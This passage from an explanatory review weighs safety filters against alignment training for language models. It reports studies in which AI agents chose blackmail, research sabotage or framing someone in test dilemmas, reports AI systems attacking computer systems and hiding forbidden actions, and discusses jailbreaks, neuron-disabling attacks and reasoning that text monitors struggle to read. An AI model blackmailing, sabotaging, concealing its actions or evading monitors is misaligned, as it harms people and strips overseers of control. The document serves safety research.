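| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The improvement also extended to ordinary jailbreaks, which need no access to the model's parameters. Across ten types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 48% to 18% for Llama-3-8B and from 53% to 33% for Llama-3.2-3B. False refusals on a test of 100 harmless questions stayed between 1% and 4%.

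Extra preference training on Gemma without switching off any neurons reduced the harm score only from 0.71 to 0.52, so the training method mattered too. When the attack could disable up to three times as many neurons, the improved models' scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below the original models' scores. But the study covers only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and excludes attackers who train the model further. Spelda and Stritecky cite earlier work in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training.

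This fragility is a weaker argument for filters than it seems, because anyone who can edit a model on their own computer can also delete the filter around it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out that anyone who gets past a filter reaches a model that is as vulnerable as before. When customers can reach a model only through a company's website, outsiders can't remove the filter or edit the neurons. The ordinary jailbreak results are more relevant there, and they show that better training can help.

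### Whether training carries over to new situations

Safety training may also fail without tampering, when the model meets a situation unlike those in its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical action in 22% of cases. Almost all the safety training for that generation of models consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that it had not prepared the model to act as an agent.

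Training directly on similar dilemmas worked surprisingly badly. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the misbehavior rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

In the best training set, a person asks for advice about their own ethical problem, and the AI gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The AI never faces a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model also behaved better in a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, the rate was 19%.

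A large set of stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles also reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of narrower training. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Training on similar dilemmas also made the test less useful for finding the underlying problem. A developer who trains a model against its own filter takes a similar risk.

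Most of these experiments used examples and documents rather than comparisons between answers, so they are evidence about alignment training in general. In the only one that involved a preference model, Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select the training examples, and the results were even worse than the 15% they got with another model as the judge. Preference training can only teach distinctions that are present in the preferences, and they think the preference model itself was poor at judging what an agent should do in these dilemmas.

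Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave a more pessimistic account in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents involved much newer models than the May experiments did.

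The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalized well, but only after trying several that didn't, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Lindsey's account suggests that narrow results are still common.

Lindsey also gives a reason to worry about filters that read only text. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These filters therefore give less warning of what a model is about to do. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read the model's activations instead.

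Training may also be faster than its reputation suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to fix ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

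Public tests can already measure these problems. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), for example, the agents used three existing benchmarks for privacy violations. A company that discovers a new kind of harm has to build such a test first, and retraining a large commercial model takes far longer than 30 minutes.

### Where the two sides differ

Few people on either side would use only one method. Anthropic trains Claude extensively and also uses classifiers. In the commissioned prompt-injection test, the Claude models resisted almost every attack before a classifier had to block it. The two sides disagree about how much a developer can rely on each method when the other fails.

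Some of the disagreement between supporters of filters and supporters of preference training comes from thinking about different harms. People who favour filters often have weapons or stolen data in mind, where a single failure can be disastrous and an expert can describe the forbidden result, while people who favour training tend to think of harms that are hard to write down. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutor whose lessons slowly become too advanced or repetitive, though each reply seems acceptable alone. A filter that checks one reply at a time would miss the problem. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that the system needs a monitor that follows the whole conversation. A supporter of preference training would rather teach the model to notice that the student is lost, since the model must be able to give a better lesson even if a monitor detects the problem.

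They also disagree about what happens in situations nobody tested. There is strong evidence that alignment training can be narrow, but most classifiers are trained networks too and can fail for the same reason, as HaloGuard did with harmless messages in Indian languages. Only simple rules in code, such as a limit on refunds, avoid this problem, and they cover only what a programmer can define exactly. Because training often generalises poorly, it makes sense to add a second, independent check, but that doesn't mean a classifier will generalise better than the model it guards.

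It is hard to decide how safe a model needs to be before the developer adds a filter. If a filter misses 5% of harmful answers regardless of which model writes them, cutting the model's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 0.1% reduces the number that reach users a hundredfold. Cutting the filter's miss rate from 5% to 0.05% would have the same effect. That may be feasible for a narrow subject such as nerve agents, but it is much less likely to be feasible for everything a general assistant might do. The filter may also miss more than 5% of the harmful answers that a well-trained model still gives, because those may be the hardest to recognise.
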